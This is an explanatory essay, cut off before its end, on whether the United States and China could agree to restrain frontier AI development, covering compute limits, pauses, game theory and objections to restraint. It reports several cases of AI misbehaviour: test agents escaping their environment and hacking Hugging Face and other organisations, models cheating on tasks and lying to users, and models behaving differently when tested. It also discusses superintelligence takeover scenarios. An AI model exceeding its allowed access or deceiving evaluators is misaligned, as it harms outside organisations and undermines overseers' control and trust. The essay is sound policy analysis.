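# Mutual restraint between the United States and China on advanced AI

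## What mutual restraint would mean between the two leading AI powers

Mutual restraint would mean that the United States and China each limit their own development of artificial intelligence because the other does the same, or on condition that it does. Companies in the two countries build almost all frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at any given time. The usual comparison to nuclear arms control is fair up to a point, but private firms make AI and sell it to hundreds of millions of people, and there is no equivalent of a warhead stockpile to count.

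The idea gained ground in 2026. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American developers, disclosed that models they were running internally had hacked other organisations. More than 1,300 employees of AI companies have signed an open letter urging the US government to back international efforts to slow the automation of AI development, according to *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report by the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank. The signatories fear loss of control, in which an AI system acts against human wishes and people can no longer stop or correct it.

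### What there is to limit

The most tangible thing the two countries could limit is the training run, the weeks or months of computation that produce a new model. Engineers measure its size in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic operations that chips perform. A large run needs chips, buildings and electricity, which outsiders can look for. The two countries could also limit capabilities, such as skill at breaking into computer networks. Capabilities are closer to what people fear, but nobody knows how capable a model is until someone has tested it.

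Governments can also hold back releases. *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, distinguishes this from slowing AI down, because a developer can keep building its next model while it delays a release. Finally, governments could limit automated AI research, in which AI systems do the research and engineering that produce their successors. Such a limit would affect the speed of progress, but it would be hard to check from abroad because the work is software running inside a company.

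Most proposals resort to training compute because it can be counted, but it is only a rough proxy for capability. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. It estimates that Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released six months later, took 5.8 × 10²⁴, about 85 times less. The two models score 147 and 148 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the institute's aggregate measure of ability. Epoch marks the Grok estimate as speculative, but even a large error would not change the conclusion that capability can rise under a FLOP limit as methods improve, unless the parties keep lowering the limit.

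### The forms it could take

A pause is a temporary halt to advancing AI capabilities, during which existing systems may stay in use and safety research may continue. OpenAI and Anthropic each made a small pause in 2026, when they stopped training their new models after the hacking incidents, strengthened their safeguards and then largely resumed training. Neither company made its pause conditional on anything a Chinese company did, so the pauses were not mutual.

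Under a capability ceiling, the parties agree on a limit to how capable AI systems may become, and usually enforce it by capping training compute. For example, a ban on training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP would have allowed OpenAI's GPT-5, at 6.6 × 10²⁵, but not Grok 4, according to Epoch AI's estimates. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, at about 1.5 × 10²⁵, could have used more than six times as much compute and stayed within the limit. The same cap would therefore burden the two sides unequally, constraining the one with more computing power first.

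Pacing slows AI progress without stopping it. The version ChinaTalk treats as most representative would restrict how much compute companies use, or how far they let AI automate their research. Such a rule may set the leader back less than it seems to, because each further step in capability takes a multiple of the compute the last one took. A company that gives up a large share of its chips therefore loses a smaller share of its progress.

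A conditional pledge is a promise to hold back that takes effect only if a named rival holds back too. For example, the United States could pledge that no American developer will start a training run above a certain size once China imposes the same limit on its own developers. The pledge requires nothing of the country making it until the rival acts, so the rival may doubt that it means much.

Rivals practise tacit restraint when they hold back without a written agreement, each watching what the other does. The closest existing example concerns the use of AI rather than its development. In November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reported that no written statement from the talks mentions this agreement. It is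 an imperfect example of tacit restraint because the two men did discuss the matter.

Under parallel restraint, each side limits itself for its own reasons, whatever the other does, and tells the other about its limits. Such limits already exist in the United States, where the government applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which took them off the market for weeks, and OpenAI agreed to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. To add the missing communication, the Center for American Progress proposes a working group in which each government would explain to the other how it uses tests and restrictions to control the pace of its own industry.

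### "Super intelligence" as an official word

In technical use, superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all cognitive work. Current models are far below that level, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). But Compton's *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that on 29 September 2026 the president signed an order making "Super Intelligence", or "SI", the federal government's preferred term for AI.

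The order's definition of SI sets no minimum level of ability. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* quotes the definition, which covers everything US law already calls artificial intelligence. That includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by humans, such as a program that recommends films. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the president also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a new legal definition, so the wording may change.

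Four days before the order, the White House announced that China had agreed to use the term as well, and that the two countries would hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The dialogue is about AI in general, so its name is not evidence that anyone is negotiating a limit on superintelligence in the technical sense. Both senses appear in the same VOA article, where Trump rejects global rules that would "stifle" superintelligence, meaning the technology as a whole, and Representative Yassamin Ansari demands a ban on "artificial superintelligence", meaning machines that people could not control.

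### The starting position in late 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lead in the United States, with Meta and xAI behind them. China has large technology groups (Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance) and younger firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu, which now trades as Z.ai. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) counts three American champions and a changing group of dozens in China. The number of firms matters for restraint because a promise from Beijing would have to bind every Chinese firm that could afford a large training run.

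Chinese models trail American ones, but the size of the gap depends on the measure. In the longest series, from Epoch AI, every model at the top of the index since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have followed seven months later on average, with a range of four to 14 months. An average over several years is a poor guide to the latest months. Epoch AI's figure for 2026 instead compares open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed ones, which stay on the developer's servers. The best open models have lagged by four months on average since January. Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, but this lag does not measure the gap between the two countries, because Chinese firms also keep some models closed, including Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, and an American open model would count on the trailing side.

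*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), compares Z.ai's GLM-5.2, from June 2026, with older closed models, but only on the ability to attack computer systems. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got as far as a model almost seven months older. The institute had found lags of 6 to 10 months in 2025, so the gap in cyber ability has narrowed. The institute warns against inferring anything about other abilities, and the result does not show whether open models will match the large jumps that closed models made in April 2026.

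How far behind DeepSeek V4 Pro appears depends heavily on the test. UK AISI placed it five months behind on the short tasks, and on the network it did worse than a second-rank model that was seven months old. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, judged it about eight months behind on a broader set of benchmarks.

Newer evidence suggests the gap is holding or widening. The joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Moonshot's July model was significantly below the most recent frontier systems. In late November, Ahmed wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) that the lag could reach nine months.

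Some published figures make the race look much closer. Caixin Global (2026) reports a gap of 2.7 per cent from Stanford University's AI Index, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, gives around 3 per cent, the lowest on record. However, these figures measure the gap in scores, not in time. On Epoch's index, the eight-point gap between the best open and closed models is about 5 per cent of the leader's score and corresponds to four months.

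China's progress depends partly on following American work closely. Its companies train on the outputs of American models, a practice called distillation, and adopt methods that American laboratories have already proven. ChinaTalk estimates that without such help China would be 13 or 14 months behind instead of six or seven. If that is right, an American slowdown would also slow China to some degree. The evidence on how much distillation contributes is thin, so the estimate should carry a wide margin of error.

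The two sides differ most in chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs the leading AI chips. TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan with lithography machines from ASML in the Netherlands, and South Korean firms supply much of the memory. No one country owns this supply chain, but most of it uses American technology, so Washington can largely decide who may buy the chips. It restricts China's access to the best ones and licenses some sales, such as those of Nvidia's H200. Chinese firms, led by Huawei, make their own chips, but Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* finds that a limited volume of advanced chips and memory still holds China back, and that plentiful electricity cannot make up for it. The leading American laboratories have roughly 16 times the AI compute of the Chinese ones, counting what Chinese firms rent abroad, according to an estimate by the Institute for Progress,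 a think tank, cited in ChinaTalk. Under an agreement to freeze compute at current levels, Beijing would therefore have to accept lasting inferiority, while an agreement on equal compute would require Washington to give up its main advantage.

### Why rivals who would both prefer restraint may race anyway

Game theorists describe the problem with two simple games. In the first, the prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. If China holds back, the United States gains by pulling ahead, and if China races, the United States must race to avoid falling behind. The same reasoning applies to China. Both therefore race, although both would have preferred that neither did.

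In an assurance game, unlike a prisoner's dilemma, each side prefers mutual restraint to every other outcome, including racing alone. The game is also called the stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all keep their posts, though any of them could leave and catch a hare alone. Each side races only if it fears that the other will. Proof that the other side is holding back can therefore be enough to keep both sides restrained, whereas a prisoner's dilemma also requires a penalty for cheating.

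Whether the two governments are in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game depends largely on what they think winning would be worth. A government that expects the first superintelligence to obey it and decide the contest is in a prisoner's dilemma. If it instead expects a rushed superintelligence to escape everyone's control, it gains nothing by building one first. Public statements seldom show which game a government is in. "We can't pause," Bessent said in September 2026, "because the Chinese won't pause." That is a real reason in an assurance game, where Chinese restraint would remove it, but in a prisoner's dilemma Washington would race whether or not China paused. The Center for American Progress allows for both readings of his remark.

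Even well-disposed rivals can fall into a security dilemma, in which one side takes a precaution for its own safety, the other sees a threat and responds, and both end up less safe. Export controls on chips are a clear example. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues that democracies need as large a lead as possible so that they have room to slow down. Beijing sees the same controls as an attempt to hold back Chinese development, and a reason to hurry with domestic chips. A precaution with no stated end point is especially hard to tell from a bid for dominance, and when Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, none had a clear answer.

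If the two sides agree, the most obvious danger is breakout, a secret or open return to capability work by a party that had promised to hold back. Epoch puts the American lead at seven months on average. Seven months of undetected work at the old pace would double that lead if the United States did it and erase it if China did, though China would probably need longer without new American models to learn from. Beijing has at least as much cause for worry as Washington, because the United States has 16 times the compute and can restart faster. The important measure is the response window, the time a country has to answer before its rival's gain becomes decisive.

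Inspection can expose a breakout early, but it does much less to solve the commitment problem, in which people doubt a promise because whoever made it will later have both the reason and the power to break it. Two governments might sign in good faith, and three years later one might find that its laboratories are a few weeks from automating AI research. It could then leave the agreement openly, expecting that the other could not catch up. A rival that foresees this will trust the promise less from the start, and may keep its own laboratories ready to race.

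## The argument that only coordinated restraint is safe

Several writers accept that Washington and Beijing would find each other's promises hard to trust, and conclude all the same that the two must hold back together, because they think every other course is worse. Their argument has five steps:

1. Nobody can yet reliably control a superintelligence.
2. If one escapes control, every state suffers, whichever of them built it.
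3. Racing shortens the time available for making the technology safe.
4. A country that stops alone gains little time, because its rival catches up.
5. The leading powers must therefore hold back together.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) defend all five. Academic critics of an AI race mostly argue that racing is dangerous, and some do not conclude that only coordinated restraint is safe.

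### Whether anyone can control a superintelligence

MIRI researchers Yudkowsky and Soares make the boldest claim. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that sufficiently capable AIs will develop goals that conflict with human ones, and that a superintelligence would easily win the conflict. They limit this claim to superintelligence built with anything like today's methods and knowledge, and do not rule out a safe one later. According to The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn*, Yudkowsky regards any political result short of an effective treaty shutting AI down as "a sad little consolation prize on the way to death".

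Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, explain why alignment, the task of making an AI act as its designers intend, looks so hard. A model's behaviour comes from billions or trillions of numbers set by an automated training process, not from code that engineers write line by line. Nobody can read the model's goals from these numbers or adjust the numbers by hand to change its goals. Current models still cheat on tasks and lie to users despite their developers' efforts. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues argue that developers who cannot solve these easier problems are unlikely to solve the harder ones in time, especially if the harder ones appear only when a failure would be irreversible.

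That is a reason for doubt, but it does not prove that everyone would die. According to a review in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, the book's thesis is unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) likewise treats disaster as a serious possibility but not a certainty.

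In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates models, found in its *Brief independent investigation* (2026) that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack. The attack took place on 11–13 July, and OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Anthropic's models breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations* (2026).

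Rendall and colleagues cite the Hugging Face attack as evidence that AIs already break rules knowingly in pursuit of reward. The attack supports the claim that developers cannot reliably control even present systems, especially since OpenAI did not know about it for a week. But OpenAI did stop its agents, and the harm was limited to particular organisations. The argument that a superintelligence would be impossible to stop and would endanger every state still rests on reasoning about systems that do not exist.

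Developers' assessments of their own models depend largely on tests. Good test results are weaker evidence of safety than they look, because frontier models can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes behave differently as a result. Rendall and colleagues note this, citing among other sources OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026. The companies' leaders do not claim that the danger is negligible either. Amodei has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10 to 25 per cent.

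The developers mainly hope that AI will do much of the alignment research itself. OpenAI planned to build an automated researcher as good as a human one, but disbanded the team responsible in 2024. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have pursued similar ideas. Scher and colleagues concede that this might work if companies were much more cautious than they are now, but object that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem and stronger ones may be too dangerous to rely on. Good results on small, well-defined research tasks would support the developers' view but not settle the dispute, which is about whether people could recognise a wrong answer on how to control a superintelligence, as they can on a small task.

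### Why the reason to race is also a reason not to

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) ask what someone must believe to want a race, then work out what follows from those beliefs. They take no position on how likely loss of control is. The title refers to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs and which a congressional commission in 2024 wanted to imitate for AI.

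An advocate of racing must believe that the first superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear-armed rival, and that governments understand this and act rationally to survive. But a rational rival that saw this coming might attack the data centres before the system was finished. It would hold off only if it did not grasp the stakes, did not know how far the project had got, or thought it could win the race itself. Katzke and Futerman argue that none of these possibilities supports racing. A rival that did not grasp the stakes would give nobody a reason to race, a project of that size could hardly stay secret, and a rival that expected to win would have to be close behind, leaving no time to spare for safety.

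If the same beliefs are correct, losing control is both worse and more likely. A system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat the country that built it. Rivals could match gradual improvement, so a system would give a decisive advantage only if its abilities rose very suddenly, which would leave little time to develop controls. Even a controlled superintelligence would let the few people in charge of it overpower the rest of their own country, so an American victory could end American democracy.

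The argument has force only against people who hold both beliefs. Someone who expects AI to change military power gradually can reject it, but also has less reason to race for superintelligence. The danger of a preventive attack is the most disputed part of the argument. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction for now. They also find it hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear power over apparently harmless research, though they think that could change if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

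Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two governments are in an assurance game. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reach the same conclusion by a different argument in *Against racing to AGI*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of cognitive work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with the prisoner's dilemma that advocates of racing describe, then revise its payoffs in three stages. The table gives one country's payoff in each outcome. The last column, calculated from their figures, shows how confident that country must be that its rival will hold back before holding back is its own better choice.

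| Assumptions | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | It holds back alone | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | No level is enough |
| Adding the dangers of a mutual race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | No level is enough |
| Adding doubts that the winner could dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Certainty, and then only a tie |
| Adding the gains from cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | More than 1 in 3 |
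| Katzke and Futerman's example | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 | More than 1 in 9 |

If *p* is the probability that the rival holds back, then in the fourth row holding back is worth 5*p* and racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*). Holding back is better when *p* is above one third.

The dangers of racing do not produce an assurance game by themselves. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum get one only by adding the benefits of cooperation, such as joint safety research and a lower risk of war, although any small extra disadvantage to racing alone would also break the tie in the third row. They ask readers to focus on the order of the payoffs, not their size. But the confidence a government would need, one in three or one in nine, depends on the size of these invented payoffs, so it is no more reliable than they are.

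### What racing does to safety work

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if racing doubles the speed of AI development, each generation of models stays at the frontier for half as long. Researchers then have half as long to study it, and to use it for safety work, before a more capable one replaces it. This is a reply to a common defence of speed, that alignment researchers learn most from the newest models and so lose nothing if those models arrive sooner.

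A race also makes safety tests less useful, because a developer that feels unable to stop is less likely to act on a warning. Some dangers need political remedies, such as laws against misuse or an agreement that keeps the loser of a race from starting a war. Better models may help people deliberate, but they cannot make legislatures act much faster.

The argument about time assumes that any extra people and chips a race brings into safety research would not make up for the lost months. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect a race to draw people and chips away from safety research, since competitors have reason to move them into capability work. That is plausible, but the events of 2026 are mixed evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused briefly after the hacking incidents, despite fierce competition. Competition may shorten safety pauses more than it prevents them, though two cases are too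 few to tell.

### What a country gains by stopping alone

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months, which is close to the average lag of seven months that Epoch AI reports. An American pause would probably delay superintelligence by longer than that, because it is easier for Chinese companies to catch up with a leader that has stopped than to keep advancing without new American models to learn from.

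The argument also depends on whether China is racing towards superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues see no clear public sign of it, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that an American race could persuade Beijing to start one. If they are right, a country that slows down alone takes a smaller risk than the fourth step of the argument implies. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say what a country should do if its rival were certain to race regardless. They consider such certainty unrealistic, though many in Washington claim to have it.

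An agreement between the two countries would not be enough either. Scher and colleagues expect that without enforcement elsewhere, the next developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. They also cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of three each year, so the parties would have to lower a limit on training compute at the same rate. Over ten years, the limit would fall by a factor of about 59,000.

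### Keeping a lead and spending it on safety

The main alternative is for the United States to get well ahead and then use its lead to slow down. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed this in 2024. At the critical moment, the country would "cash in" part of its lead by doing extra work on alignment, then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. The plan is attractive largely because it does not require anyone to trust Beijing.

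Rendall and colleagues doubt that Aschenbrenner's plan would work. He assumed that China would not attack before the United States succeeded, and that the United States could then intimidate or disarm China without unacceptable losses. He also assumed that an American government would want to use its lead to work on safety, but they write that the Trump administration has shown little concern for alignment. A later administration might behave differently, though the other objections would apply under any president.

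A seven-month lead gives the leading country at most about seven months of unhurried work before a rival reaches the same level, and less if the rival steals the model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think AI companies cannot yet prevent a determined state from doing that. A lead of several years would give much more time, but it would also give China a stronger reason to resort to sabotage or attack while it still could. Whatever the size of the lead, the leader would have to slow down when victory seemed closest, and a government that cannot restrain its own developers today has no obvious reason to expect to manage it then.

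### When restraint is the only safe course

Scher and colleagues say that a halt is the only acceptable answer to the risk of an AI takeover. Katzke and Futerman make the weaker claim that cooperation is preferable and strategically sound. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider international cooperation essential to any acceptable strategy, but they also take deterrence seriously. In the version they examine, each country threatens to sabotage any project in the other that comes close to superintelligence, which could slow both sides without a treaty. However, they worry that deterrence would break down as methods improved and projects no longer needed large data centres, and that a mistaken attack could lead to nuclear war.

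Rendall and colleagues are the most doubtful about limits on capability, because in the long run better methods may let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. They put more hope in safety research that the two countries do together, or that one does alone and shares. No state wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. For a similar reason, the United States shared information about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because it did not want an unauthorised Soviet launch. This research requires no promise from the other side, but it helps only if someone works out how to control a superintelligence before anyone builds one.

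Whether restraint is necessary therefore depends first on whether alignment will take longer than the US lead lasts. If a few more months of work would be enough, the United States could use its lead to finish the work and would not need an agreement, though a joint slowdown would still be better because it carries less risk of war. If alignment needs five or ten years, on present evidence no lead would be long enough, and both countries would have to hold back. Scher and colleagues want to prepare for a halt that could last decades. If developers can solve alignment while racing, the risk of losing control gives no reason for restraint, and the case for it must rest on the dangers of war and concentrated power.

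The chance of catastrophe also matters, but a high chance is not always enough to make a government hold back. Scher and colleagues argue that no government would accept a 10 per cent chance of extinction from any other technology. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which a government would accept that risk from AI. Suppose Washington sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds a superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if America does not. If it thinks domination by China would be as bad as extinction, it will build. At intermediate risks like these, an agreement that reduced the chance of a Chinese superintelligence to below 10 per cent would reverse the decision. So would a belief that extinction is much worse than domination.

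Coordination matters less when a government thinks the risk is either very low or very high. A government that put the chance of catastrophe near zero would see little need for restraint. One that accepted Yudkowsky and Soares's argument would stop whatever its rival did, because it would see building the machine as suicide. It would still want the rival to stop, but its own restraint would not depend on the rival's promise. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, find the same pattern in a formal model. Each state prefers to pause even if the other races when the cost of losing control is high enough compared with the value of winning.

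Roussel and colleagues assume that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. They base this partly on a survey of more than 2,700 researchers, in which between 38 and 51 per cent of those asked saw at least a 10 per cent chance of one. About half or more put the chance lower, and all the answers were opinions, because nobody can measure the risk. If the risk is near 15 per cent and the lead is about seven months, joint restraint looks better than a race. The MIRI researchers believe that alignment will take years, though nobody has shown this. If it will, joint restraint is the only safe course.

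## The argument that restraint is naive or self-defeating

Critics of restraint make six main objections. They argue that China would not stop, or that it would promise to stop and then cheat. They also argue that other countries would catch up while the United States and China waited, that a pause would make AI more dangerous, that people would die because of the delay, and that only an intrusive state could enforce a halt. Chinese critics also argue that an American call for a slowdown is a way of containing China.

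Many critics argue against a halt that binds only the United States, then apply their conclusion to any halt. The United States would certainly give up its lead if it stopped alone, but under an agreement it would lose that lead only if China cheated and got away with it. Governments could settle much of the argument by checking facts, such as what inspectors can detect. Checking facts would do less to settle the dispute over lives, which depends largely on whether people not yet born should count.

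### China will not stop

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until it has strong public support and scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and controllable. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, objected that the United States would fall behind. Roussel and colleagues quote the criticism that a moratorium would "delay innovation, empower bureaucracies, and hand an enormous advantage to China". The example was Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, who had announced a roadmap to superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment.

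When Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF 2026), another Washington think tank, warned that a US ban would give China a strategic advantage "without eliminating the underlying risks". On this view, a superintelligence that can escape from an American laboratory can also escape from a Chinese one, so Americans would lose the race and still face the danger.

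ITIF was arguing against an American ban. The signatories of the Statement want a general one, so Pethokoukis's objection applies to them only if China would ignore a general ban. Alibaba's plans are weak evidence that it would. The press was already covering them on 4 October 2025, according to CSET's *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* (2025), a notice from a Georgetown University research centre. The Statement came out later that month, so Wu was not defying it. Alibaba's planned spending is also small by American standards. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* compares Alibaba's $53 billion over three years with the roughly $650 billion that the big American cloud companies plan to spend in one year. This compares one company with several, but Alibaba is among the largest in China.

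It is unclear how seriously to take the roadmap. Afra, in a guest column for ChinaTalk, presents Wu as a true believer in superintelligence. In its introduction to the column, ChinaTalk accepts that he seemed sincere but argues that investors' rewards for AI spending explain the roadmap better. In any case, Wu made his plans when nobody had asked Chinese companies to stop. American companies have larger plans, and a critic in Beijing could cite them as proof that the United States will never stop.

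The Chinese government's intentions are harder to establish. Brookings describes national programmes to put AI into manufacturing, health care and government services. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that the American story of a race may rest on misconceptions about what China wants. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks people linked to the United States constructed almost all of that story. They add that AI development is not yet as secretive as the nuclear arms race was. But the press article that CSET describes challenged the common belief that China cares only about practical applications. China's priorities could also change.

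The objection is strong against a unilateral American halt, since the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. But it does not show that China would refuse a joint halt. The United States could find out by offering to stop if China stops too, and it would lose little if China refused.

### China will sign and cheat

AEI's *Stop the AI Pause* cites the Soviet Union, which ignored a Cold War treaty against biological weapons and raced ahead with its own programme. The article argues against a "unilateral halt", but a country that stops alone has no treaty for its rival to break. The Soviet example is an objection to agreements, in which the side that keeps its word may lose.

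In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who has long warned about superintelligence, lists ways a pause could backfire. An agreement might drive development into covert programmes. It might also cause a conflict when countries accuse each other of cheating, and a false accusation could be as dangerous as a true one.

The main reply is that inspectors could check compliance, and some people who do not trust China make it too. Beall (2025) told a committee of the House of Representatives that the United States should out-compete China commercially and militarily. But he also said that the superintelligence race "cannot be won – only survived", and that a deal might be possible if the two sides could verify it. Bostrom himself suggests a limited version. If American and Chinese projects are level when dangerous systems are close, both countries could suspend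 large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors confirm that the biggest AI centres are idle.

A pause that leaves existing AI systems in use would be harder to verify than one that shuts data centres down. An idle data centre is fairly easy to check because it uses little electricity, but inspectors at a working one must establish that it is running existing models and not training a new one. Inspectors would also struggle to notice a better training method, which a small team could develop on relatively few chips. Roussel and colleagues, who argue that a moratorium can be in each state's own interest, accept that a lack of verification could still make it unworkable.

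The objection therefore still stands, but it is about how much a cheat could gain before anyone noticed, and the two governments could measure some of that. They could hold trial inspections in which each side tries to hide a training run, and record how often the inspectors find it. Until they do, confident claims that China could or could not cheat undetected are guesses.

### Restraint as containment

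Chinese critics, in turn, see an American call for restraint as an attempt to hold China back. In September 2026 Amodei published an essay that called for the industry to slow down and accepted that a global slowdown would need China's cooperation. He also asked Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to stop Chinese companies from using data centres abroad. The Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China’s AI development* reports that Global Times, a state newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" full of measures to contain China. China's commerce ministry took it as proof that the United States wants technological hegemony.

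Global Times then interviewed three researchers, and *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports their arguments. Xiang Ligang, who comments on technology policy, saw a contradiction in asking China to cooperate while working to slow it down and widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen, argued that once people describe AI as deciding national security and the future of civilisation, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" rather than an ordinary business. A state newspaper chose these three, so their views show what Beijing is content to print, and other Chinese scholars may disagree.

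Amodei argues in defence that a lead gives democracies room to slow down safely. Washington could also bargain with its chip controls, and it would have less to offer if it dropped them before talks began. But this works only if Washington is willing to ease the controls in return for Chinese restraint. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asks what cooperation would look like if the United States wants China's help on safety while limiting its access to computing power, according to the Los Angeles Times.

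Xiao's remark about competition shows that Anthropic has an interest in the controls, but a company can profit from a policy that is also right. Xiang's charge is harder to answer. It counts against a plan to contain China first and negotiate afterwards, but not against mutual restraint itself. Washington could test the charge by naming the verified Chinese limits it would accept in exchange for relaxing its chip controls, and if no limit would be enough, the charge is correct.

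### Other developers will catch up

A pause could benefit no one even if both governments honored it. Bostrom warns that a pause could move the work to less scrupulous developers or less cooperative countries, or drive it underground. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 projects in 37 countries working on artificial general intelligence, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. They also describe the "unilateralist's curse", the tendency for the least cautious of many independent actors to decide the outcome for everyone.

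But most of those projects have far less computing power than the leaders, and the United States could keep the best chips from them. A joint halt would also deprive followers of new models to copy. The objection is therefore much weaker against a joint halt than against a halt by the United States alone, which would leave China, its closest competitor, free to continue.

Followers could still build on open models. If they needed a couple of years to catch up, as the MIRI researchers estimate, the United States and China could safely pause alone for a year, but a five-year pause would require other governments to join or the two powers to deny them chips. Governments can track how many advanced chips other countries hold and how fast methods improve during a pause.

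### A pause could make AI more dangerous

If the two countries stop training new models while their factories keep making chips and their researchers keep improving methods, developers can use all the accumulated chips and methods at once when the pause ends. Bostrom calls this buildup an overhang and fears it would cause explosive advances that would be riskier than steady progress. People would also have missed the chance to learn to live with weaker systems first.

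If methods kept improving at the estimated rate of threefold a year during a two-year pause, the same chips could do nine times as much work by the end of it. Any new chips would add to that gain.

Governments could limit the jump by raising the permitted size of training runs in small steps, or by restricting the number of chips during the pause. Both measures depend on the pause ending by agreement. If it collapsed because one side cheated or withdrew, each country would use its saved-up chips to race, with less trust than before. The overhang is therefore mainly an argument against a fragile pause, and how fragile a pause would be depends on the inspections meant to catch cheating.

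The other danger is that safety researchers would lose the frontier systems they learn from. Bostrom assumes that they make only moderate progress until a system capable of AGI exists. Once they can study that system, he assumes, progress is very fast for weeks or months, fast for about a year, close to the earlier pace for several years, and then very slow. On these assumptions, a pause now would do little for safety, and it could make people less willing to pause later, when it mattered.

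Researchers could keep using existing models during a pause and would have longer to study them. Whether this makes up for the lack of newer models depends on how closely today's systems resemble the dangerous ones. Bostrom's phases are plausible assumptions rather than measurements.

If Bostrom is right, the best time to pause is late in AI development, when the temptation to refuse would be strongest and there would be no time left to devise inspections. He says the leading company has a lead of only a few months, so it could not pause for long by itself. The United States and China would therefore have reason to start negotiating early, even if the pause itself should come late.

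### Delay costs lives

ITIF's *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake* (2025) treats the case for a ban as speculation and describes current AI systems as "powerful tools, not autonomous threats". The Hugging Face attack seven months later weakens that description, but not ITIF's argument that a ban would delay the benefits of more capable AI. In opposing the Sanders and Casar bill, ITIF said these could include faster medical discoveries and scientific research and lower costs for families.

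Bostrom turns the same idea into a calculation that does not depend on the danger being small. About 170,000 people die every day, many of them from diseases or ageing that a superintelligence might cure. He therefore compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, rather than to Russian roulette.

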